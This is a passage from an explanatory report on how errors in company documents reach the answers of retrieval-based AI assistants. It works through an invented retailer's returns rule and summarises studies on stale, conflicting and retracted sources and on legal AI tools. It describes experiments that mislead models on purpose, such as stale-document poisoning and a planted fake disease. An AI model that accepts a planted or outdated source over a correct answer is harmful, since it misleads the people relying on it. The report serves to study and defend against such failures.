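Every practice cost money and staff time. A financial firm with a chatbot for regulatory questions considered arranging its documents in a hierarchy. The team thought this would help technically, but the firm rejected the idea as too complex and "disproportionate to the costs".

The protective practices also kept useful material out. At an industrial company piloting Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the interviewee said that "management does not want any customer data in AI systems". The interviewee thought Copilot would have been great for searching old project files and drafting from them, but the company excluded documents that might contain sensitive client information. It also couldn't tell which project files were free of protected data. Sorting them would have taken work, so a blanket exclusion was the easier way to be safe, and employees couldn't use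 Copilot to search an archive that might have answered their questions.

Friedrich and colleagues studied which practices contribute to a system's success by asking interviewees which ones they thought helped, then matching those practices to an existing model of what makes such systems work. A practice counted as a contribution if it ought to strengthen some part of that model. They did not measure success or compare the answers of a system with manual checks to those of one without, so the popularity of manual checks is not evidence that they work. Most of the six systems used data of low sensitivity, and a hospital or tax office might need quite different practices.

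### Whom the researchers did not ask

Both studies rely on people who build or introduce AI systems. Friedrich and colleagues spoke mostly to engineers, developers and project leads, and their interviewee closest to the content side was a data governance employee at the industrial company. Neither study includes interviews with the people who write and own the documents, or with anyone who had acted on a wrong answer.

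Only two companies were found to have assigned responsibility, but the true number could be higher, because an engineer may not know that the legal department has an owner for every policy. Still, the project team won't contact an owner it has never heard of when the assistant gives an outdated rule.

Policy experts had to test the answers of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's pilot chatbot, according to the university's chief information officer, who calls the work "knowledge curation". EDUCAUSE reports that the university is developing ways to involve the experts earlier, but not what the experts think of the extra work. They may be less enthusiastic than the technology office if they are like the municipal staff who liked the idea of data governance but avoided its tasks.

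Customers could report what happened after the answer, which builders rarely see. The kettle buyer, for example, paid for postage and got her kettle back. None of the 26 challenges covers how a wrong answer affects the person who relies on it.

Surveys from 2026 cover many more organizations, but they are more informative about programs and plans than about who owns the documents. Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026) reports a survey of 505 data and analytics leaders at larger companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, conducted in the second half of 2025 by a university center and a data-software company. Of the leaders, 48% had not yet put in place a program to govern the data used for AI, yet 87% felt very or somewhat prepared for AI in governance and compliance. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% felt prepared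 without having such a program. These leaders were judging their own work, as were the banks that rated themselves more favorably than their supervisors did. A program also doesn't guarantee that each document has an owner, so the share of companies with owners for their AI sources could be well below the 52% with programs.

ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 740 senior business and technology leaders, reported that 38% struggled with data that doesn't update. The vendor recommends a more advanced kind of RAG to fix this, so it has an interest in a high figure.

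Companies may soon give the job to support agents, who have not had it before. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported that 58% of customer service leaders aim to retrain support agents as knowledge management specialists, because both AI systems and self-service pages need accurate, up-to-date content. The figure appears to come from Gartner's survey of 321 leaders worldwide in September and October 2025, and it measures intentions. Support agents have an advantage over engineers and policy authors because customers complain to them. An agent at the retailer would have heard about the kettle within days, though she would still have needed someone with the authority to withdraw the handbook.

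## How does an error in a source reach answers and spread?

The retailer's old handbook still contains the sentence "Customers may return any item within 60 days of purchase." Nobody edited the file when the rule changed, so software that watches for edits did not flag it. The sentence passes through several programs and people before it reaches the kettle buyer, and each of them can stop it, hide it or multiply it.

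### From the handbook to the customer and back

An error first spreads through copies of the source. If a store manager saved the PDF to her own computer and printed the returns chapter for the staff room, both copies would keep the error after the original was corrected. A link to the original would lead to the corrected version.

A search index can store the same error in several chunks of text. If three chunks from the handbook give the wrong returns period and one from the returns page gives the right one, a search is more likely to find the wrong period. Builders can reduce this risk by labeling each chunk with its date and source and limiting the search to current chunks.

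The model then writes, "You have 60 days from purchase," and the system shows the handbook passage as evidence. A customer who checks the answer against the passage finds that they agree. Showing the source is a good way to catch generation errors, but here the source itself is wrong, so showing it makes the wrong answer look verified.

People who know far more than a customer also miss errors in AI answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. The scientists found wrong and incomplete answers unaided, but a structured checklist seemed to help them notice subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. The study was small, but its subjects were about as well placed as anyone to catch mistakes.

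Whether the retailer discovers the error depends on who handles the return. If the warehouse refuses the kettle, the customer complains and someone may look into it. If she takes it to a store instead, a clerk who learned the rule from the same handbook may accept it on day 41. She then has no reason to complain, the retailer loses a little money, and nobody finds out that the assistant was wrong.

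The answer can also become a source. Suppose a support agent asks the assistant about returns and pastes the reply into an email template, and a colleague turns the template into a help article in April. The article is newer than the returns page and doesn't mention the handbook. Once the software indexes the article, the assistant can retrieve its own mistake from it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) use the term *cross-layer cascade* for a failure that spreads from one part of such a loop to others.

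### One wrong answer, many possible faults

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, argues that organizations often blame the model for failures that began with outdated documents or poor retrieval. It offers no data, but the claim is plausible because a wrong answer such as "Yes, you can still return the kettle" doesn't reveal what caused the error.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers into 16 types by the step that caused them: chunking, retrieval, reranking or generation. In reranking, another model re-sorts the retrieved chunks and passes on only the best. They deliberately left out faults in the corpus. The table applies five of their types to the kettle question and adds the source error.

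| Fault | How it produces "yes" | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source error (not in the classification) | The system finds the old handbook's rule and repeats it | Withdraw the handbook |
| Context mismatch (chunking) | "For goods sold before 1 March" ends one chunk and "60 days" begins the next | Split the text at paragraphs or headings |
| Missed retrieval | The search finds passages on refunds but none with a time limit, and the model guesses | Improve the search or fetch more chunks |
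| Low recall (reranking) | The search finds the returns page, but the reranker drops it | Train the reranker on the retailer's own documents |
| Reliance on training (generation) | The model uses last year's rule, which was in its training text | Train or instruct the model to decline when the passages lack the answer |
| Numerical error (generation) | The model has the 30-day rule but miscounts the days since 10 March | Let ordinary software calculate the date |

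Leung and colleagues built a system like those companies use and asked it 3,108 English questions. An automated judge marked 832 answers wrong and traced 239 of them to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. Only 34 of the wrong answers were mainly invented content, the most publicized fault. These counts are rough, because when the researchers checked 377 wrong answers by hand, they agreed with the judge about the responsible step only 58% of the time and attributed errors to retrieval more often than it did.

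They then split the text at sentence ends and passed more chunks to the model, which cut the wrong answers from 832 to 534. Neither change would have corrected the retailer's handbook. Passing on more chunks might also bring in the returns page, but the result would then depend on how the model handles the conflict between the two documents.

The same system made no chunking errors on a second set of questions, because people had prepared the source texts as self-contained paragraphs. A content team could do something similar by putting the date and the time limit in the same sentence.

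### How many customers get the wrong answer

Suppose the assistant opened to customers on 10 March and answers 2,000 questions a day, 3% of them about returns. The old handbook decides 40% of those answers, and the retailer discovers the problem on 24 April, 45 days after the opening. These numbers are invented, but the formula works for any error of this kind:

**Wrong answers = questions per day × share on the topic × share decided by the wrong source × days until discovery**

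This gives 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 24 wrong answers a day, and 24 × 45 = 1,080 in all.

Each remedy changes a different factor.

| Factor | Remedy | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per day | Open the assistant to a tenth of customers at first | 2,000 to 200 | 108 |
| Share on the topic | Send half of the returns questions to staff | 3% to 1.5% | 540 |
| Share decided by the wrong source | Make the search prefer the returns page | 40% to 10% | 270 |
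| Days until discovery | Have the warehouse report refused returns every week | 45 to 7 | 168 |

The factors multiply, so halving any one halves the total, and halving all four reduces it to about 68. Sending questions to staff helps only if the staff don't look up the rule in the same handbook.

The error is hard to find by sampling. Twenty-four answers are 1.2% of a day's total, so a reviewer who reads 20 random answers a day would see none of them on about four days in five. To recognize the error when she did see one, she would also have to know that the rule had changed.

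The total of 1,080 is correct only if every customer bought her goods since 1 March. If a quarter of the questions come from people like the toaster buyer, who still has 60 days, 18 customers a day get wrong answers because of the handbook, or 810 in all. Many of them will return their goods within 30 days anyway and lose nothing. The formula also leaves out everything that happens after the first answer, such as the help article.

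### Data cascades before chatbots

Researchers described such delayed effects before companies connected chatbots to their documents. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warning in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They defined *data cascades* as compounding events in which data problems cause harm later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% reported two or more in a given project.

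In one case, models trained to detect eye disease on clean images failed in use because of small specks of dust on the pictures. Teams often noticed such problems late because they had few ways of measuring them, and the results included costly rework, abandoned projects and harm to affected communities. Sambasivan and colleagues thought most cascades were avoidable and blamed the habit of valuing models above data.

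The researchers found their interviewees through professional networks and referrals, so the 92% is not an estimate for all AI projects. The interviewees' teams were mostly training models, not giving finished models documents to consult. The study still explains well why the retailer's error could last 45 days, since the people who chose the data rarely saw the damage.

### Retracted papers in live tools

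Science is a convenient field for studying how corrections spread, because a journal that retracts a paper publishes a dated notice. Researchers can then check whether an AI tool's answers reflect the retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked for an overview of each paper's topic and for relevant articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, did so in 8. The researchers also asked each tool to summarize the paper and say whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 papers. None of the three research tools got all five right for any paper.

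The specialist tools did less well than one would expect. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm from outside, that several of them rely on fixed databases that they don't regularly synchronize with live sources. That would be the retailer's index problem on a larger scale. The test was also small, at fifteen papers, and the companies have released newer models since.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work and mentioned the retraction in only 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both figures). Each question described the paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so a chatbot was right to identify the retracted paper but should also have mentioned the retraction. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper,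 but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

Models without web access do much worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 29 as retracted and the worst 19, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong. The test shows what the models' weights contain, not what users of a search-connected chatbot would see. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the same failure in another small model, which gave confident answers that did not reflect later corrections.

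### An invented disease and invented references

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, describes how she planted an error. In early 2024 she and her team published blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one stated, "This entire paper is made up."

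That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some chatbots also suggested it to people who described only their symptoms, though Osmanovic Thunström says they raised more common explanations first. The invented name probably helped the error spread, because no genuine page about bixonimania existed to contradict the fake ones.

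The error then reached a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström says this raised the disease's standing with the chatbots. The error thus went from source to answer to new source, although the last step rests on her account, and the 2024 chatbots are long out of date. The journal retracted the study in March 2026.

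Invented references have spread in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Even before chatbots, some references matched no known work because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only the increase over that earlier rate. It estimated that the papers in its four collections would contain 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone, after extending the trend from August to the end of the year.

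The usual checks caught few of the invented references. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived publication. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that don't exist, because other papers cite them. An author who looks one up there may find an entry and conclude that the work is real.

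Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in company knowledge bases, since there is no citation index to check a policy memo against. They did not examine any knowledge bases, but the argument is plausible, since the retailer, for example, has nothing like a journal's reviewers between its support agents and its help pages.

### Simulated loops and agents' memories

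The evidence on assistants that repeatedly draw on their own output comes mostly from experiments, although *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a substantial share of the references language models cite is AI-generated. The paper then simulated models retrieving documents they had written themselves. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model eventually gave essentially the same response every time. Models also cited these documents more often than the original references, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

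Collapse makes answers less varied, which would suit a shop that wants every customer to hear the same return period, but not if the answers settled on the wrong one, 60 days. The assistant would then stop giving the occasional 30-day answer that could have alerted someone to the conflict. The simulations don't show how often answers settle on a wrong one, or how quickly this would happen in a corpus where people keep adding their own documents.

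Some AI agents also keep a *memory*, a store of notes and past tasks that the software looks up later. Nobody chose or approved this corpus. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a simulated driving agent that stored its own imperfect runs with a version that stored the correct routes, and found an immediate gap in performance. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced wrong answers that a system saved and reused in later conversations, and found that how long they lasted depended on the type of memory and how the system organized it.

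*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates *propagation*, in which a stored error affects later behavior, from *reproduction*, in which the agent writes the error into a new rule. Suppose the retailer's assistant saves a note that it approved a return on day 41. If it looks up the note and approves another late return, the error has propagated. If it concludes from several such notes that "returns are fine up to 60 days" and saves that, the error has reproduced. Removing the error would then require deleting both the rule and the notes, because the agent could write the rule again from the notes.

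### Why correcting the original does not correct the copies

On 24 April the content team replaces the old handbook. The three old chunks are still in the index, and the help article, the email template and the printout in the staff room still give 60 days. A person or program made each of these as a separate text before the correction, and nothing links them to the handbook. A search for "60 days" won't find them all if, for example, the help article says "two months".

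The formula therefore needs a separate count for each copy, using that copy's share of the answers and number of days. Suppose the leftover chunks determine 20% of the answers about returns for another 10 days, until the AI team clears them out. That adds 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 × 10 = 120 wrong answers. If the help article determines 10% for 60 days before anyone notices it, it adds another 360. The total rises from 1,080 to 1,560, and nearly a third of the wrong answers come after the retailer's initial fix.

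A correction reaches a copy only if the copy regularly checks the original or if somebody knows where the copy is and changes it. Neither happened with Sandy Island, which stayed on digital maps for decades after the French charts dropped it. Thelwall points out that archived versions of retracted papers, and Wikipedia pages based on them, can still mislead readers. Publicity sometimes spreads a correction instead. Several AI systems began to give corrected answers about bixonimania after *Nature* reported the experiment, but a correction to a retailer's return period won't get news coverage.

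Customers also have the wrong information, in memory or in saved chats. To reach them, the retailer would need the assistant's logs and a way to contact those customers, which it may not have if they asked without signing in. Some laws require the keeper of a record to pass corrections on to those who received it, which is practical only if the organization has kept track of the recipients.

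## What do models do when documents conflict or are out of date?

A company can seldom be sure it has found every copy of an old rule, so its assistant will sometimes receive the old and new rules together. Experiments since 2025 show that models then often answer from the wrong one. The model's capability seems to matter less than how the search selects documents and how clearly each document shows when it applies.

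### Why a search fetches both rules

An old rule matches a question about as well as its replacement does, as with the retailer's two return periods. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the same example in reverse, with a policy amended from 30 days to 60.

The right passage can even rank below the wrong ones. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked about a setting that is missing from version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, but present in later versions. The 2.0 page ranked last of seven because the other pages describe the setting. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a release note announcing the fix for a security hole ranked 420th among 2,300 documents for a question about the hole. The note shared little vocabulary with the question, so the system answered that the hole was still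 open. A memo from the retailer's legal department headed "Amendment to terms of sale" could rank low for the same reason.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 219,463 current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions, and one with an outdated answer for 88%. When they made the search favor recent documents, outdated answers appeared for only 50% of questions, but current answers also appeared less often, for 70%.

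### Three kinds of conflict

Two documents can contradict each other, as the retailer's handbook and returns page do. A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. If the training text included last year's returns page, the model may still favor 60 days even when it is given the 30-day rule.

Old and new versions of a rule can also differ while both are correct, each for its own period. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an encyclopedia, whose editors overwrite an old fact. When a tax code is amended, the earlier version stays valid for the period it covered, so which version to use depends on the date in question. The retailer has the same kind of conflict, because its 60-day rule still applies to the toaster buyer.

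### What one outdated passage does

Ouyang and colleagues also gave three models from 2024 a mix of passages. They told the models the current date and when each document was last modified, and instructed them to prefer the newest information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the researchers reported the average score as a percentage.

Passages with an outdated answer to the question lowered models' scores much more than irrelevant passages, which did little harm. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.7 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, their scores fell to 67.0 and 48.2.

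The order of the passages also affected scores, and the effect differed by model. With one current and one outdated passage, the 70B model scored 83.9 when the newest came first and 61.0 when the oldest did. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.8 with the newest first and 61.5 with the oldest first. Sorting passages by date could therefore improve one model's answers and make another's much worse.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how models respond to outdated documents when they already know the right answer. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine on deference to federal agencies. They first asked models about each reversal without documents, kept the questions a model got right, and asked those again with one outdated document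 attached.

When given the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

The study's main runs included an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, so a high figure partly reflects that instruction. The result is still a reason for caution, because companies often give their assistants much the same instruction to stop them from inventing answers. The retailer's assistant is more vulnerable to errors in its documents than GPT-5.5 was, because it probably has no correct answer in its weights.

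Models also make the opposite mistake. Sobhani and colleagues wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025, and found that models often kept a confident answer from training even when given the correct legal text. When the supplied version did not apply on the date in question, the models noticed and answered correctly at most 26.7% of the time. Both studies suggest that models adjust poorly to whether a document still applies.

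### Pick, blend, report or decline

A model with two conflicting passages can pick one, blend them, report the conflict or decline to answer. The right choice depends on the kind of conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, asked annotators to classify 458 questions by the kind of disagreement among real Google results. If some results were out of date, a good response gave the newest figure and could mention the older ones. If experts disagreed, it summarized both sides. If a source was wrong, it ignored that source.

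Across six model setups, 59 to 68% of responses handled the conflict appropriately. For questions with a single correct answer, 87 to 92% of responses included it, so many of the failures were in how the model presented the answer. One response about the television series *Prison Break* gave the correct premiere date of its fifth season, then added a wrong date from another website as the day of "release". When information was outdated, models often hedged by listing several figures. The retailer's equivalent would be "You have 30 days, although some purchases have 60", which doesn't tell the kettle buyer which period applies.

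When models pick a side, they often follow the majority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The models generally preferred facts attributed to governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The retailer's index has three chunks with the old rule and one with the new, so a model may favor the old rule.

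Most of the 13 models also rarely declined. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", Qwen2.5 32B gave it a 59% probability for unattributed facts, but OLMo-2 32B gave it only 0.2%. Newer models do decline when the corpus has no answer. In Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues' *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on the files of an invented company, GPT-5.4 handled all 20 such questions correctly. Declining is harder when the corpus contains an outdated rule, because the rule looks like an answer.

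Models do worse when they face several conflicts at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with a varying mix of correct, irrelevant and deliberately falsified documents. For a question about when Michael Jordan was born, the documents gave 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a planted false date of 1998. A response had to include every valid answer supported by its documents and leave out any planted ones.

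The best ordinary RAG system, using Llama 3.3 70B, did this for 32.6% of questions. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate raised the figure to only 34.4%. The strict scoring partly explains the low numbers. In a separate test without false documents, ordinary RAG did worse as the number of documents supporting each valid answer became more unequal, because the models tended to drop the answer with fewer documents.

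A correct answer can also hide a conflict between documents. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) tested the same 25 questions on four small corpora: clean documents, clean documents plus altered copies with false facts, badly structured documents, and a mixture of all these. The corpus with the altered copies had the highest average similarity between questions and retrieved passages (0.884), but its answers agreed least with the passages they were based on (0.878, against 0.984 for the clean corpus).

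In four cases, the system gave the right answer although a retrieved passage contradicted it. For example, it correctly dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, although one retrieved passage said 28 January. The study ran each question only once per corpus, on the researchers' own platform, and the same model wrote and graded the answers, so the exact scores mean little. The four cases still show why checking only the answers is risky. A tester who saw the retailer's assistant answer "30 days" would approve it, but a customer who worded the question differently might be told 60.

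### What dates and labels change

Dates alone do little to help models recognize that a rule is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which an official source gave the day the old rule stopped applying. They showed models the same old document with the question dated either before or after that day, and the answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

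A document's publication date doesn't show when its rule applies, but software can still use the date to rank passages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues found that, with accurate dates, this ranking cut the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but incorrect dates could favor the outdated document.

Xu's scoring formula makes the weakness easy to see:

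**Score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links to other passages**

Freshness halves every 30 days. On 20 April the retailer's returns page is 50 days old, so its freshness is 0.31 and adds 0.08 to its score. A handbook last saved four years ago gets almost nothing for freshness, and the page ranks well above it. But if somebody saved the handbook again on 5 March to correct a phone number, its freshness is 0.35 and the handbook ranks slightly above the page. By late August the returns page's freshness will be below 0.02, although its rule is still in force.

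Xu's full method ranked the right passage first for 62% of held-out questions about invented policies, compared with 31% for plain similarity search. It also cut outdated answers from 35% to 13%. Xu created both the policies and the method, so the method may do less well on documents whose dates are as unreliable as the handbook's.

Labeling a source as authoritative can lead models to accept its errors. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a single note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. More authoritative wording had a stronger effect. If the retailer marks its handbook "official policy" and forgets to update it, the label will probably make the old rule more persuasive to a model.

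A label such as "updated" can be wrong. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system that stores facts for AI agents. For 84 of 150 questions, the system returned an entry that it had marked as updated but that still contained the old text.

Instructions have mixed results. When Cattan and colleagues told models which kind of conflict they faced, the share of appropriate responses rose by an average of 24 percentage points. When the models had to identify the kind of conflict themselves before answering, the gain was 9 points. Telling models to prefer the newest information did not prevent the large drops that Ouyang and colleagues found. None of these experiments tested a company's own precedence rule, such as "the website overrides the handbook". Such a rule would probably help because it removes a choice the model makes badly, but only when the search has fetched both documents.

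### Filtering by version

Another approach keeps outdated passages away from the model. VersionRAG, a system by Stuhlmann and colleagues, records which document and version each passage comes from. A language model identifies the document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only there. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences, because an answer such as "this feature arrived in version 3.13" may not appear in either version's text.

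The paper's 2025 release reported 90% accuracy, against 58% for plain RAG, on the team's own test, according to Xu. The revised paper uses two new tests, on software documentation and amended British laws, and reports a larger gap in seven of eight comparisons, the exception being Qwen3 32B on the software questions.

| Model | Software: plain RAG | Software: VersionRAG | Law: plain RAG | Law: VersionRAG |
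|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.8% | 89.4% | 24.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40.5% | 94.4% | 24.5% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 34.3% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6% | 84.2% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from the version labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, a much simpler system that only filtered passages by document and version reached 85.5% on the software questions. A language model generated every question. The researchers deliberately included many that depend on versions, so a company whose customers rarely ask such questions should expect a smaller benefit.

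*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a similar filter in a working system for government services. The filter removes clauses that are no longer in force or do not apply to the place, type of applicant or period in question. On 200 questions, the system scored 97.7, compared with 88.1 for the comparison system.

Neither filter would solve the retailer's problem automatically. The handbook and the returns page are separate documents, and the old handbook has no newer version. Somebody has to record that the returns page replaced one rule in the handbook.

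### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Newer and larger models do better in some respects. Llama 3.1 70B resisted outdated passages better than the 8B version, and large models used an explicit end date almost perfectly. But GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers, and Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size when a model simply received an outdated document.

Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the best averaged 68.5%. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' software test, GPT-5.4 mini did worse than Qwen3 32B when both used plain RAG, but better when both used VersionRAG. A model's score can also depend on the search method. On Sun and colleagues' 20 questions about conflicting company documents, GPT-5.4 got 90% right with a keyword search and 60% with a search by meaning, a difference of six questions.

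Stronger models released since then may handle these tests better, but some of the gap should remain however good the model is. If two passages give different return periods and nothing in or around them indicates which sales each covers, the model lacks the information to choose between them. A better model might notice the conflict and ask which period applies.

### The kettle and the toaster

On 20 April the assistant receives three handbook passages that give the return period as 60 days and the returns page, which gives it as 30. The experiments suggest that it will often tell the kettle buyer she still has time. It may also mention both periods, and it probably won't decline to answer.

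Marking the handbook rule "no longer valid from 1 March" would correct her answer but make another one wrong. The toaster buyer asks on the same day, and a model that compares the question date with the label would apply the 30-day rule and tell him he is too late, although he has until 29 April. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, whether the end date had passed depended on when somebody asked, but the retailer's rule depends on when the customer bought the goods.

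The two passages should therefore read "60 days for goods sold before 1 March" and "30 days for goods sold from 1 March". The assistant also needs to get the purchase date from the customer or the order system, and then match it to the right rule. In Sobhani and colleagues' test, accuracy on questions that only implied the relevant date reached 59.7%. That test used customs rules with many amendments, whereas the retailer has changed its rule once, so a current model would probably do much better here.

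### Why company documents are different

Many tests use conflicts that are easier to spot than those in a company's documents. Researchers often change one value and leave the rest of the text alone, so the contradiction is plain once both passages are side by side. *CLASH* (2026), a study of contradictions in policy documents, argues that real contradictions are rarely obvious. Whether two clauses conflict may depend on whom each covers and on an exception in the next paragraph, so results from generated documents may not carry over to real ones.

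Some answers also depend on several amendments, so the newest document alone is not enough. In an example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), a builder asks which grade of concrete to use for a station. The correct answer is grade 40 for the station and possibly grade 30 for detached retaining walls, and finding it requires tracing changes through three documents from different years.

Company files are also harder to search than web pages. Sun and colleagues measured how similar each document was to its ten nearest neighbors. The average was 0.83 for the files of Onyx, the software company behind the study, and 0.69 for a collection of web pages. The more alike the documents are, the more near misses a search has to sort through. Onyx is only one company, but the result is believable because shared templates and repeated project names are common.

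In other respects the tests are harsher. The customs documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, and RAMDocs gives no credit for an incomplete answer. The models also could not phone the person who wrote a rule, as a retailer can.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, lists as an unresolved question how a system should choose which source to trust when sources conflict. It proposes testing a model on the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible false one, and with too little evidence to decide. A model that accepts the false update as readily as the genuine one has only become easier to persuade. The retailer could run this test with the real returns page, with a fake page promising 90 days, and with neither page.

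## Do vetted sources make answers correct?

The retailer could avoid conflicts between its documents by letting the assistant read only those an expert has checked. Suppose the policy author approves the new returns page and the AI team removes everything else from the index. The kettle buyer then gets the right answer, but a customer with a gift receipt gets no answer or a guess, because only the handbook covered gift receipts.

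Law and medicine are good fields for testing the idea on a larger scale, because publishers and public bodies in both were paying experts to select and update reference material long before anyone connected a language model to it.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Most American lawyers do their research on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw or on LexisNexis. Both companies added AI assistants to these databases in late 2023, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the promise with 202 questions. They registered the questions before the main test, so they could not pick questions to make the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption.

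The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct statement without a source.

| Tool | Corpus | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, legal treatises | 65% | 18% | 17% |
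| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides written by the publisher's lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The third tool had the most carefully edited corpus, with more than 650 lawyers writing and maintaining its guides, but it gave the fewest complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated.

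Many of the errors came from misreading good sources. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in a decision on loan fraud. When asked about abortion law, the Practical Law tool explained a test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, although all three guides it cited discussed the change. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor search (47%), followed by sources that did not apply to the question (38%).

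Some of the inapplicable sources were overruled cases. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A legal publisher can't delete overruled cases, because lawyers need them to understand later ones, much as the retailer still needs its 60-day rule for older sales.

The test is now dated, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool even before the paper was finished. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, so their error rates don't estimate how often lawyers encountered errors in daily work.

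### Newer legal tests

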